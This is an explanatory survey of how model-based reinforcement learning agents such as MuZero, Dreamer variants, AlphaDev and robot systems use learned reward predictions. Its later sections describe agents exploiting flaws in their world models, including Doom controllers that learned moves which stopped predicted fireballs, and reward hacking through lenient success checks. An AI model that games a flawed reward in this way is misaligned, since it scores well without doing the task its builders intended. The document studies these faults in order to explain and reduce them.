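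The model's error matters if the builder changes the reward, for example by counting a draw as a loss. The real move is still worth 0 on average because it never produces a draw, but the draw the model predicts is now worth −1. Even a correct, handwritten reward function would be scoring a future that doesn't happen.

Grimm and colleagues showed that as a builder adds policies and value functions to the sets a model must satisfy, fewer models qualify, until only a correct description of the environment remains. A model trained on one game's reward has to satisfy only a small set. This helps if the model's capacity is limited and the task never changes, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to replace the reward.

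More training data partly explains why MuZero succeeds where the reward-only Dreamer failed. According to Hafner and colleagues, MuZero used 20 billion Atari frames, a hundred times as many as DreamerV2. But MuZero Reanalyze did well with 200 million, so data can't be the full explanation. MuZero also gets much more information from each frame than a model that predicts only reward, because it predicts value and policy too. In Pong, the reward is 0 on nearly every step, but the value target changes as the ball approaches the paddle, and the search supplies a new policy target for every position.

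### When predicting cost is enough

Yi Tian, Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues prove that a reward-like signal is enough in one setting, linear quadratic Gaussian control. In this standard control theory problem, the system's next state is a linear function of its present state and the control, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost is quadratic. The agent gets indirect, noisy observations and learns a latent state by predicting costs, without ever predicting an observation. The proof shows that a finite amount of data is enough to learn a near-optimal controller this way.

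The method depends on predicting costs over several steps. For example, a cart might move by its velocity at each step and have a cost equal to the square of its position. At position 2, its current cost is 4 whatever its velocity. Over three steps, a stationary cart incurs costs of 4, 4 and 4, while one moving at −1 incurs costs of 4, 1 and 0. To predict the sequence, the latent state has to include velocity.

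The guarantee also covers only what affects the costs. If the cart carries a light whose brightness never affects its motion or its cost, no sequence of costs, however long, trains the model to represent brightness. A controller for the original cost doesn't need that information, but a controller for a later cost that includes brightness would. Atari games and robot cameras are also far from linear, so the theory supports the principle behind MuZero but doesn't explain how well MuZero works in those settings.

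EfficientZero is evidence that, with little data, MuZero's own training signals are not enough in practice. It adds a self-supervised loss that pulls the model's predicted states towards the encodings of real observations. The targets come from the observations themselves, so the loss uses no reward. When Ye and colleagues removed it, the mean score on 26 Atari games fell from 194% of human performance to 88%, and the median from 109% to 34%. Removing the value prefix, which is EfficientZero's change to reward prediction, lowered the scores less. So an agent built on value equivalence gained more from learning about its observations than from better reward prediction, at least with two hours of play.

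### Dreamer without image reconstruction

Several variants of Dreamer drop the image decoder, usually because reconstructing backgrounds wastes capacity. Whether reward then takes over reconstruction's role in shaping the world model's weights depends on what replaces the decoder.

Reward plays a large part in shaping the world model's weights in MuDreamer, which Maxime Burchi and Radu Timofte introduced in 2024. The model learns by predicting reward, the value function and the agent's previous actions. Because value summarizes future reward, the task shapes the latent state much more than it does in DreamerV3. Action prediction partly offsets this, since the latent state must also capture what the agent's actions changed, whether or not those changes were rewarded. Burchi and Timofte report that MuDreamer performs better than DreamerV3 when they replace the background with unrelated video,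 and comparably on Atari with limited data.

R2-Dreamer keeps the emphasis on observations. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, compare the latent state, after a linear projection, with an embedding of the current image. They calculate how each number in one list correlates with each number in the other across a batch. The loss pushes the correlation between matching numbers towards 1 and all the others towards 0:

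L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

C holds the correlations and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes the latent state follow the image, and the second stops the numbers from all carrying the same information. If the encoder gave every scene the same description, nothing would correlate and the first term would be large.

Morihira and colleagues kept DreamerV3's reward, continuation, dynamics and value training but used a different observation loss. Their agent was competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, and trained 1.59 times faster. It did substantially better on a set of tasks with very small objects, including one with the target shrunk to a third of its size. These tasks pose the same problem as Video Pinball, and the new observation loss dealt with it without increasing the weight on reward. Because both agents had the same reward training,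 the comparison can't show how much reward contributed to either.

In NE-Dreamer, a transformer predicts the encoder's embedding of the next image from the history of latent states and actions, according to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026). Reward doesn't supply this target either. According to the same paper, DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer also differ in their extra predictors and loss weights, so a difference between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of one loss.

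HarmonyDream, from Haoyu Ma and colleagues, keeps the decoder and deliberately gives reward more influence. Its starting point is the imbalance described above, where thousands of pixels outweigh one reward. For each loss L, the agent learns a scale σ and minimizes

L/σ + ln(1 + σ)

Each loss is divided by its own σ, which is larger for larger losses, and the logarithm stops σ from growing without limit. If the image loss is 1,000 and the reward loss is 1, the best values of σ are about 1,001 and 1.62. The scaled losses are then about 1.00 and 0.62, so the ratio between them falls from 1,000 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1.

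In HarmonyDream, Ma and colleagues report gains of 10 to 69 percentage points on robot tasks with camera input. They also found that reward modelling alone gave too poor a signal for learning from limited data, as the first Dreamer's results had suggested. Their work suggests that reward gradients made little difference in DreamerV2 because they were too weak to help, not because they are dispensable, as is usually concluded. A builder who stops the gradient may therefore lose little performance compared with standard Dreamer, but rather more compared with the best version of it.

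### What separate weights leave unchanged

The evidence suggests that a builder can often keep reward error out of the world model with an acceptable drop in return, if observations give the model enough to learn from and the training loss emphasizes the details that matter. The drop ranged from almost nothing on most Atari games to about a quarter of the return in the driving simulator. The evidence doesn't support keeping reward error out when observations are weak or the model doesn't learn to predict them.

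All the gradient-stopping experiments scored agents on the reward they had trained with. They therefore leave largely untested the main reason for wanting separate weights, which is that the same world model could be reused with a different reward.

Even with the gradient stopped, reward can still affect the world model's weights because, as with PETS, the reward an agent pursues determines which experience the model learns from. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* prevents task reward from affecting the model through either gradients or data during exploration. One policy explores for an intrinsic reward and gathers the data, while a separate policy and a detached reward predictor learn the task without changing the world model or the explorer. When the agent later adapts to the task with a small amount of new experience, the task reward does update the shared model.

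Dreamer 4's attention mask doesn't stop reward gradients from reaching the dynamics model. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a reproduction of Dreamer 4 that keeps the mask, and in one variant the reward error still backpropagates into the dynamics model.

Reward can still determine what the policy learns even when its weights are completely separate from the world model's. The robot system in *Dream to Remember* (2026) freezes its world model's encoder and uses demonstrations to train a small classifier on top of it for each task. States after the task's completion count as successes, and a sample of the other states count as failures. The classifier never alters the world model and stays frozen while the policy adapts. But its output is the reward in imagined rollouts, which end once its confidence passes 0.90. If it mistakes a nearly closed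 drawer for a closed one, the policy can learn to stop there despite the separation between the two networks.

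## What happens to reward when these agents are put to practical use?

Few of these agents have reached production. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) describes two lasting uses. MuZero chooses compression settings for YouTube videos, and AlphaDev, a version of AlphaZero, discovered sorting and hashing routines that are now in two widely used C++ libraries. Only the YouTube system runs a trained network, because the libraries contain just AlphaDev's finished code. Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaZero reduced the share of underused hardware in a data centre by up to 19%, but only in experimental trials.

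The other systems below produced their results in experiments, some of them on real robots or open mathematical problems. (According to The Decoder, the US Air Force has also used an algorithm based on MuZero, ARTUµ, to control sensors and navigation systems in flight.)

### Compressing video to a size limit

A video encoder has to decide how heavily to compress each frame. In VP9, a format YouTube uses, it does this by choosing a quantization parameter (QP) from 0 to 255. A low QP keeps more detail but takes more bits. The user sets a target bitrate, the number of bits per second of video, and the encoder should deliver the best picture it can without exceeding that rate. This takes planning, because if a clip starts with a person talking and ends with a sports highlight, any bits used on the talking are no longer available for the highlight.

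Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, gave this job to a version of MuZero that they call MuZero-RC. They measured picture quality as PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR rises as MSE, the mean squared difference between the original and compressed pixels, falls, so a higher PSNR is better. The encoder calculates the PSNR and bitrate of the whole video after it finishes encoding.

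The usual way to build a limit into a reward is to subtract λ times the excess bitrate from the quality score. But no single λ suits every video, since the limit is easier to meet for a static interview than for a football match. Mandhane and colleagues tried this method, and even after repeated tuning, their agent needed 256% more bits than libvpx, the standard VP9 software, for the same quality.

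They replaced it with "self-competition". For each combination of video and target, the program keeps moving averages of the agent's past PSNR and past overshoot (bitrate minus target). When the agent finishes a new encoding, the program compares it with these averages:

- If the new encoding or the average is over the limit, the reward is +1 when the new overshoot is no larger than the average, and −1 otherwise.
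- If both are within the limit, the reward is +1 when the new PSNR is at least the average, and −1 otherwise.

### An external reward that depends on the agent's past

Suppose the average PSNR for one clip is 36.0 and every encoding stays within the limit. An encoding with a PSNR of 36.2 would earn +1. The agent instead produces one at 36.4, which also earns +1. The published pseudocode gives the newest result 90% of the weight, so the average becomes 0.1 × 36.0 + 0.9 × 36.4, or 36.36. The encoding at 36.2 would now earn −1, although the video, the target and the compressed picture are the same.

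This reward still passes the source test. The encoder measures quality and size, a fixed rule compares them with the record, and training changes neither the measurements nor the rule. But the record consists of the agent's own results, so the agent affects the standard for its later encodings. In principle, it could encode a clip badly to make the next win easier. Training gives it no incentive to, because each encoding is a separate episode and the return includes only that episode's reward.

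The moving standard also changes what the value output means. The network has to estimate the chance of beating the averages without receiving them as inputs. A value of 0 means roughly even odds of beating the agent's recent results, whether those were poor or excellent.

Fortune (2022) described the standard as the agent's previous best score, with 0 points for falling short. Unlike a best score, which can only rise, an average also falls after bad results, so a clip becomes easier to win again if the agent gets worse at it.

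### What MuZero-RC saved

MuZero-RC has no reward predictor. Its training loss covers the policy, the value and four extra predictions: the PSNR and size of the last frame, and the expected PSNR and bitrate of the whole video. During training, the search runs 200 simulations and scores them by the value output, as MuZero probably does in board games. Mandhane and colleagues found the extra predictions crucial for learning how encoding works. The written rule compares two of the predicted quantities with the record, but the search doesn't apply the rule to the predictions.

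The table gives results on 3,062 five-second clips. VMAF is another quality measure, designed to match how people perceive video. The augmented version compares PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot instead of PSNR alone, so the agent also gains by using fewer bits when it can't improve the picture.

| | libvpx | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved at equal PSNR | – | 4.72% | 6.28% |
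| Bits saved at equal VMAF | – | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Encodings over the limit | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Over the limit by more than 5% | 6.13% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Within 5% of the target | 71.34% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

Both agents kept to the limit much better than libvpx, but most of the saving disappears when VMAF replaces PSNR as the quality measure. Although the reward was external and accurately measured, the agent mainly improved the metric its builders had chosen, which only approximates what viewers notice.

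DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. Live traffic contains different videos from the test set, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the agent did worse there. By June 2023, Google DeepMind had extended the work to decisions about how the encoder groups frames and which ones it uses as references.

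After training, Mandhane and colleagues took the QP with the highest probability in the policy output, because running a search for every frame would take too long. Presumably the live system does the same. If so, it doesn't search or estimate value, and it doesn't need the record of past encodings.

### AlphaTensor's exact check

AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search into a single-player game. The game starts with a tensor, a fixed three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the multiplication of two matrices of a given size. On each move the player subtracts a simple piece from the tensor, and each piece corresponds to one multiplication in the finished algorithm. If the player reaches a tensor of zeros, the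 moves form a correct algorithm, and ordinary arithmetic is enough to check it.

The program subtracts 1 point for each move. For 2 × 2 matrices, the school method takes eight multiplications and scores −8, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes seven and scores −7. If the player runs out of moves, the program also subtracts an upper bound on the number of pieces still needed. With a limit of ten moves and a bound of 4, for example, the score would be −14. This penalty comes from a formula, but it is less exact than the check for zeros because the true number of pieces needed may be smaller.

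Fawzi and colleagues also ran a version with a measured reward. Once the player had a correct algorithm, the program timed it on a particular chip and subtracted a multiple of the running time from the reward. These algorithms ran faster than Strassen's method on the chip they were tuned for, but did less well on a different one.

As in AlphaZero, the search uses the true rules, and a network estimates the return from the point where the search stops. Fawzi and colleagues made this estimate optimistic because they needed one excellent game rather than a high average. The agent found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. An overoptimistic estimate can waste search time, but it can't make an incorrect algorithm pass the check. Once the agent has found an algorithm, people can use it without the network or the search.

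### AlphaDev's slow measurement

AlphaDev builds programs one processor instruction at a time. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) rewarded it for correctness and speed. To score correctness, the environment runs the program so far on test inputs and compares its outputs with the right answers.

The strength of this check depends on the tests. For a routine that sorts three numbers, the tests cover every possible order. For VarInt, a routine that decodes stored data, Mankowitz and colleagues used 80 inputs that cover common cases, so a program could pass them all and still fail on an unusual input.

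The reward for speed took two forms. Where a program has no branches, its length predicts its running time well, so a penalty for each added instruction is enough. Programs with branches have to be timed. The benchmarking service runs a program on 10,000 random inputs, repeats this until it has 1,000 measurements from several machines, and takes the fifth percentile, because interference from other processes mostly makes a program look slower than it is.

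Measuring running time takes far too long to repeat for every program the search considers. AlphaDev therefore has two value outputs, one for correctness and one for running time, and the search uses the second instead of a measured time. Mankowitz and colleagues measured the running time of fewer than 0.002% of the generated programs. If that share applies to the largest search, which covered 12 million programs, they timed fewer than 240.

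| | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Is the remaining tensor zero? | Are the outputs on the test inputs right? |
| Penalty | 1 per move, plus a bound on what remains at the limit | Program length |
| Measurement | Running time on a chosen chip (optional) | Running time on several machines |
| Network's estimate during search | Return from the current position | Correctness and running time |

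AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers was one instruction shorter than the best human version, and its routine for five was four instructions shorter. People then translated the routines into C++ and submitted them for review. For five numbers, they chose a 43-instruction version over the 42-instruction record because it gave faster C++ code, although the length penalty would have ranked the shorter version higher. The resulting code, which runs without a policy, a search or a value output, speeds up sorting by up to 70% for five elements and about 1.7% for more than 250,000.

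### Rewards on physical robots

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained DreamerV2 on four real robots without a simulator. They wrote a reward formula for each robot, and Dreamer's reward network learned to predict the resulting rewards from latent states.

The most elaborate formula was for a four-legged robot that had to roll off its back, stand up and walk. It adds up five terms:

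- Upright: (u + 1)/2, where u is 1 if the robot's body is upright and −1 if it is upside down.
- Hips, shoulders and knees: three terms, each 1 at a chosen set of joint angles and lower the further the joints are from it.
- Velocity: 5(d · s + 1), where d is the share of the motion that is forward and s is forward speed as a fraction of the target speed, up to 1.

(The printed formula for the first term has a minus sign, but it must be a slip, since only a plus lets the terms add up to the stated maximum of 14.)

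Each reward term counts only while all the earlier ones are at least 0.7, so a robot on its back gets nothing for bending its knees correctly. In the right pose but without forward motion, its reward is 4 + 5 = 9. The reward rises to 11.5 for walking straight ahead at half the target speed and 14 at full speed. People chose the joint angles, the threshold of 0.7, the target speed and the weight of 5, which together lead the robot through the task in stages. People also carried the robot back whenever it reached the edge of the training area. It learned to walk in about an hour.

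The two robot arms, which moved objects between bins, had much simpler rewards. Picking up an object earned +1, dropping it in the same bin −1, and dropping it in the other bin +10. The program detected a grasp when the gripper closed only partway. This check is simple and needs no camera, but anything that kept the gripper from closing fully would count as an object. Without the penalty for dropping an object in the same bin, an arm could collect points by repeatedly lifting and releasing the same ball. Rainbow and PPO, two agents without world models, got stuck doing this on one of the arms even with the penalty. Dreamer learned to move 2.5 objects a minute on that arm in 8 hours.

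Wu and colleagues also built some knowledge of the task into that arm's controls. The arm could move up and down only while holding something, and the gripper opened automatically above the correct bin. For the fourth robot, a small wheeled one, the reward was the negative of its distance from a goal. The reward program needed the robot's position, while the policy received only an image from above.

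The second arm stood near large windows, and its performance collapsed at sunrise, when shadows and bright light changed the camera image. It recovered after about five hours of further training. The grasp check does not depend on light, so the arm probably kept receiving correct rewards while its world model and reward network adjusted to the new images. A reward computed from the same camera could have failed along with the policy.

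Wu and colleagues mention that a hand-written function of the decoded sensor readings could replace the reward network. This looks feasible for the arms, since the gripper's position is one of those readings. It would be harder for the walking robot, because the listed inputs include joint angles, orientation and angular velocity but not forward speed. To act, a trained robot needs the policy and the parts of the world model that track the latent state. It needs new rewards only if it keeps learning, as one of the arms did at sunrise.

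### Learned judges for generated video

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most learn by copying demonstrations, so they get little training in recovering from mistakes. Several systems from 2025 continue their training inside a video model, where failures do no physical damage. Physical sensors can't measure what happens in generated video, so another network usually has to estimate whether the robot succeeded.

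*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to judge whether a robot's attempt succeeded. It first trains a video model on a large collection of robot recordings. Most of these show successes, so it then trains the video model further on the policy's own attempts to teach it what failure looks like. It trains the classifier separately, on real attempts. The final clip of a successful attempt is a positive example, and earlier clips and clips from failed attempts are negative ones. In a generated video, the classifier scores one short clip after another, and the whole attempt counts as a success if any clip scores above a threshold.

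The policy then learns by comparing attempts from the same starting images, a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the weight on each attempt is

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Zhu and colleagues argue that reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing the task, is less likely when whole attempts are judged instead of short predictions. That seems right, since a half-finished movement is hard to score. But the classifier can still make mistakes, and it passes a whole attempt if it accepts any one clip. If it wrongly accepts 1% of clips and the errors are independent, it will pass a failed attempt of 20 clips with a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Neighbouring clips look alike, so the real figure would probably be lower.

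GRPO can give such a mistake a lot of influence. If all eight attempts in a group fail and the classifier labels them correctly, WMPO discards the group because there is nothing to compare. If the classifier wrongly labels one a success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the false success gets a weight of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. On a task that the policy almost never completes, false successes could therefore supply most of the training signal. Unlike Dreamer 4, WMPO also drops the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy.

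*World-Env* (2025) uses a vision-language model as the judge. The program calculates the robot's next pose from its action and the known geometry of the arm, and a learned simulator predicts the next image from that pose. The judge produces the reward from the images so far and the written goal. A builder can describe a new task in words, but the judge may misread the images or the goal.

*VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also uses a learned simulator and calls its rewards "verified", which can mislead because a check inside the simulator applies only to predicted events. The paper reports better results with 400 training iterations than a supervised baseline reached with 150,000, though an iteration that generates several rollouts may take much more computation than a supervised one.

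In all three systems, only the policy has to run on the robot after training. The simulator and the judge become useful again if the builder wants to train the policy further.

A learned judge isn't always needed to compute reward. *DiffDreamer* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a drone to follow moving targets and fly through moving gates. It calculates the drone's position, speed and orientation with physics equations, and uses a learned world model to predict how the targets and gates move. Written functions can therefore compute the rewards from the predicted state, as in PILCO and PETS. Training sends gradients from smooth motion rewards directly through the physics equations, while a critic handles events such as passing a gate. The trained policy also controlled a real drone in proof-of-concept flights.

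### The count, and why builders depart from external reward

The table covers the seven systems whose treatment of reward is clear enough to classify. The last column lists what must run when the result is used.

| System | Source | Decision | Weights | Replacement | Runs after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero-RC | Pass | Fail | Fail, through the value output | Fail | Policy |
| AlphaTensor | Pass | Partly | Does not apply | Fail | The discovered algorithm |
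| AlphaDev | Pass | Partly | Does not apply | Fail | The discovered code |
| DayDreamer | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Policy and state tracking |
| DiffDreamer | Pass | Pass, with a critic for gate events | Probably fail | Fail | Policy and state tracking |
| WMPO | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Policy |
| World-Env | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Policy |

World-Env fails the source test because its reward comes from a trained judge. WMPO's classifier, by contrast, learns from the outcomes of real attempts. Six of the seven systems pass the source test, one passes the decision test, two pass the weights test and none passes the replacement test. As with the research agents, these totals depend on which systems were selected.

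Failing the replacement test may not matter much when retraining is quick relative to how often the objective changes. To make MuZero-RC optimize VMAF, a builder would change the quality measure in the rule and train again. Training took about 15 hours on Google's hardware, while AlphaDev needed at most two days and AlphaTensor a week. Retraining is a minor drawback for a codec whose objective changes every few years, but it would be a serious one for a robot that receives a new task every hour.

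Developers move away from an external reward function for three recurring reasons. The first is that the model's predicted states don't provide the quantities a written reward rule needs. DayDreamer predicts latent vectors, and WMPO predicts video. DiffDreamer avoids this problem only because engineers already have good equations for a drone's motion.

Measurement can also be impractical. AlphaDev could in principle time every program, and MuZero-RC could run the real encoder for each imagined choice, but doing so would make their searches far slower. On a robot, each measurement takes time and adds wear to the machine.

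The third reason is sparse reward, which would remain even with faster instruments or readable states. A five-second clip at 30 frames a second requires about 150 choices of QP before the reward arrives. Even if applying the written rule took no time or computation, most simulations would stop long before the last frame and depend on a learned value, as in the corridor example.

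## What goes wrong when an agent optimises predicted reward?

Most of the agents described so far plan or train a policy by maximizing rewards that a network predicts. Three faults can make the predictions misleading. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for leaving a cup on a shelf:

| Fault | What the plan would really do | State the world model predicts | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed reward | Leave the cup on the shelf | Cup on the shelf | 0 |
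| False reward | Leave the cup on the table | Cup on the table | 1 |
| False state | Knock the cup to the floor | Cup on the shelf | 1 |

In the last row, the reward predictor is right, since a cup on the shelf is worth 1. The error is in the world model, so a correct written reward function would also return 1. In all three cases the real reward signal is correct, which distinguishes these faults from reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that produces the signal.

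Errors that make a plan look better do more damage than their average size suggests, because the agent picks the plan with the highest predicted return. A more thorough search can therefore make its choice worse. Suppose 1,000 plans would each really return 5, and the predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 8.2 on average, so the agent will choose that plan over one that reliably returns 7. With only ten such plans, the highest prediction would be about 6.5 on average, and the agent would usually choose the plan that returns 7.

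### Rewards that the predictor misses

*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) compared DreamerV3's predicted rewards with the real ones on four tasks where large rewards are rare. In its version of RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm has to push one block into a bin, push another off the table and press a green button, in that order. Each completed subtask earns 300, on top of a reward of typically 0 to 10 per step. The reward predictor did not reliably detect that the second subtask was complete, and the agent got stuck after learning the first.

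In Earthmoving, a wheel loader has to pick up rocks and dump them into a truck. The predictor missed the reward for dumping, and the agent often dropped the rocks outside the truck.

Part of the difficulty is that the reward for the first RoboDesk task arrives when the block touches the bin, and the camera image doesn't show exactly when that happens. Lee and colleagues suspect that the usual squared-error loss then trains the predictor to omit the reward. Suppose one step earns a reward of 9 and the steps around it earn 0. Predicting the 9 one step late gives an error of 9 on two steps, for a total squared error of 162, while always predicting 0 gives an error of 9 on only one step, for a total of 81.

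This can't be the full explanation. A predictor that is unsure which of nine steps will earn the reward could output 1 on each of them, which has a squared error of 72 and gives the correct total. DreamerV3's two-hot loss also allows this prediction. A shortage of examples probably contributes, since the agent did better when Lee and colleagues drew half of its training sequences from those containing a rare reward. Enlarging the reward network made almost no difference.

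### Smoothing the reward

Lee and colleagues' solution is to spread each recorded reward over neighbouring steps before training:

r̃ₜ = Σᵢ fᵢ rₜ₊ᵢ, with i from −L to L and Σᵢ fᵢ = 1

r is the original reward, r̃ is the smoothed one, and the weights f determine how the reward is spread. With equal weights over nine steps, the reward of 9 becomes 1 on each step from four before the event to four after it. A prediction that is one step late now has a squared error of 2, while always predicting 0 has an error of 9, so predicting the reward slightly late gives a lower loss than leaving it out.

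The agent trains only on smoothed rewards. These still pass the source test, because a fixed formula computes them outside the network, but the builder has changed the reward signal to make it easier to predict. Lee and colleagues prove that spreading rewards only to later steps leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent's state includes its history. They have no such guarantee for the equal weights above, which also spread rewards to earlier steps, so the reward on a step depends on what the agent does next.

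Smoothing in both directions substantially improved DreamerV3 on RoboDesk, Earthmoving and a task in which a robot hand rotates a block. It also helped two other model-based agents, TD-MPC and MBPO, on the hand task. It made little difference on seven standard control tasks and six Atari games, where reward prediction was already fairly easy.

Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, was the exception. Smoothing improved reward prediction for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached, but smoothing in both directions made the agent play worse. When rewards are spread to earlier steps, the network has to predict them before the agent earns them, and in Crafter these predictions were often wrong. Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by smoothing in one direction at a time. Spreading rewards only to later steps gave the best results, and spreading them only to earlier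 steps gave the worst. This suggests that smoothing led the network to miss fewer rewards but predict more false ones, and that the false ones did more harm.

Lee and colleagues say that DreamerV3's critic learns only from predicted rewards, so they may have used a version without the replay loss described earlier. That loss would have only partly reduced the damage, as the pickaxe example showed.

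### Does a more accurate reward predictor make a better agent?

An earlier study, *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020), seems to contradict these findings. Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues tested agents that plan in a learned model, without a policy or value function, on seven simulated control tasks with camera images as input. They built two world model designs in several sizes, let each agent collect its own data, and measured how prediction error correlated with the final score.

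If accuracy helps, the correlation should be negative. It was negative in 13 of 14 cases for errors in predicted images, although three of those were close to zero. It was positive in 10 of 14 cases for errors in predicted reward. Many of the reward correlations were strong, but their signs differed. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the correlation was −0.85 for one design and +0.93 for the other.

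Babaeizadeh and colleagues then trained five designs on the same recordings. This time, lower reward error went with higher scores on five of the seven tasks, with a correlation of −0.98 on the cheetah-running task. One of the two exceptions, catching a ball in a cup, is uninformative because every design scored over 900 out of 1,000. But each correlation is based on just five designs, and only the cheetah's is too strong to dismiss easily as chance.

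Exploration probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. An agent that collects its own data can have a low reward error because it keeps visiting the same few situations. For example, a model that predicted only reward scored about 205 at catching the ball when it collected its own data, and 985 when it learned from the shared recordings. (The second figure is the 90th percentile of 100 episodes, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement.)

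Average error is also a poor measure of how much harm a predictor does. If one step in 1,000 earns a reward of 1, a predictor that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.001, but it is useless. A predictor that is 0.05 too high on every step has a larger error, 0.0025, but ranks plans of equal length correctly.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Lee and colleagues examined specific rewards that the predictor missed and what the agent then failed to learn, while Babaeizadeh and colleagues related overall error to overall score. Lee and colleagues say the earlier study covered only frequent rewards, but Babaeizadeh and colleagues call the rewards in two of their seven tasks sparse.

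Even perfect predictions did not guarantee a good score. When Babaeizadeh and colleagues let the planner use the real simulator, with exact states and rewards, it scored 85 on a task where an arm has to reach a target. The agents with learned models scored between 480 and 801. The planner looked only a short way ahead, so it often found no reward within that range. The learned models may have helped by wrongly predicting some reward near the target, which would have guided the planner towards it.

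### An agent that exploited its dream

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported a well-known case of false states in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They used Take Cover, a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. Their world model learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, which they called a dream.

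Some controllers learned to move in ways that stopped the predicted monsters from firing at all. These movements did not work in the real game, so a controller could do very well in the dream and badly in the game. The scoring rule counted steps survived in both, so the fault was in the world model, which had predicted safe situations that would not occur. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes an agent in this position as optimizing against a neural network's quirks.

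Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the dream more random. Their world model outputs probabilities for the next frame, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the program samples from them. At a higher temperature, a trick that relies on an exact sequence of predictions works less often, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. Controllers that did well in these harder dreams generally did better in the real game. One survived an average of 1,092 steps in the game, which was longer than it lasted in the dream and above the 750 needed to solve the task.

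The added randomness makes exploits less reliable but leaves the model's mistakes in place. It also makes legitimate tactics less reliable, so a dream with too much randomness would teach the controller very little. *World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, states that this kind of training needs a model accurate enough for its purpose and complete enough for the problem. A high score in the dream can't establish either, so the builder still has to test the controller in the real game.

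### How far can MuZero's model be trusted?

MuZero's search considers many actions the agent would not normally take, so its model has to be accurate for those too. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. It compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real game gave.

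The predictions for MuZero's usual behaviour were almost exact over short sequences, but the error grew with length up to the longest sequences tested. These were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same lengths the model had trained on.

He and colleagues then tested every sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole (256 from each starting state) and every sequence of 4 actions in the other two games. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also made large errors when evaluating the policies that the same agents learned later. These errors limit planning, because an agent can't find a better policy by searching a model that gives that policy the wrong score.

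To test planning directly, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value output with random play inside the model and stopped using the policy output to guide the search. The search could go 16 steps ahead in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. This was a severe test, since the model had trained on sequences of at most 10 steps. The search had some success in Cart Pole, but much less than the same search using the real game's rules, and it failed completely in the other two games. When the policy output guided the search again, planning improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

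The policy term in MuZero's selection rule makes the search more efficient, as it did in AlphaZero. It also keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, but this leaves less room to improve on the existing policy. Even so, the complete agent, with its value output in place, played substantially better with search than without it.

These tests can't separate false rewards from false states, because no one can check MuZero's latent states against the real game.

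### Why an exploit almost always exists

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when a world model can lead an agent to prefer the worse of two policies. Let T be the real environment's transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, and let T′ be the agent's learned version. J_T(π) is the expected return of policy π under T. The pair T and T′ is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

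J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

π has a higher real return than π′, but the world model predicts a higher return for π′. This error depends only on how the model orders the two policies. If the real returns are 8 for π and 7 for π′, a model that predicts 5 and 4 is inaccurate but ranks them correctly, while a model that predicts 7.4 and 7.6 is more accurate but ranks them wrongly.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that includes all small variations on at least one policy. On such a set, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless the two models rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

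Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, p and q. Near the current policy, the real return rises by 2 for each unit of p and by 1 for each unit of q, while the model's predicted return rises by 1 for each unit of p and by 2 for each unit of q. If training lowers p by 0.01 and raises q by 0.01, the predicted return rises by about 0.01 and the real return falls by about 0.01. A change like this is always available unless the gradients of the two returns point in the same direction at every policy, in which case both returns rank all policies identically.

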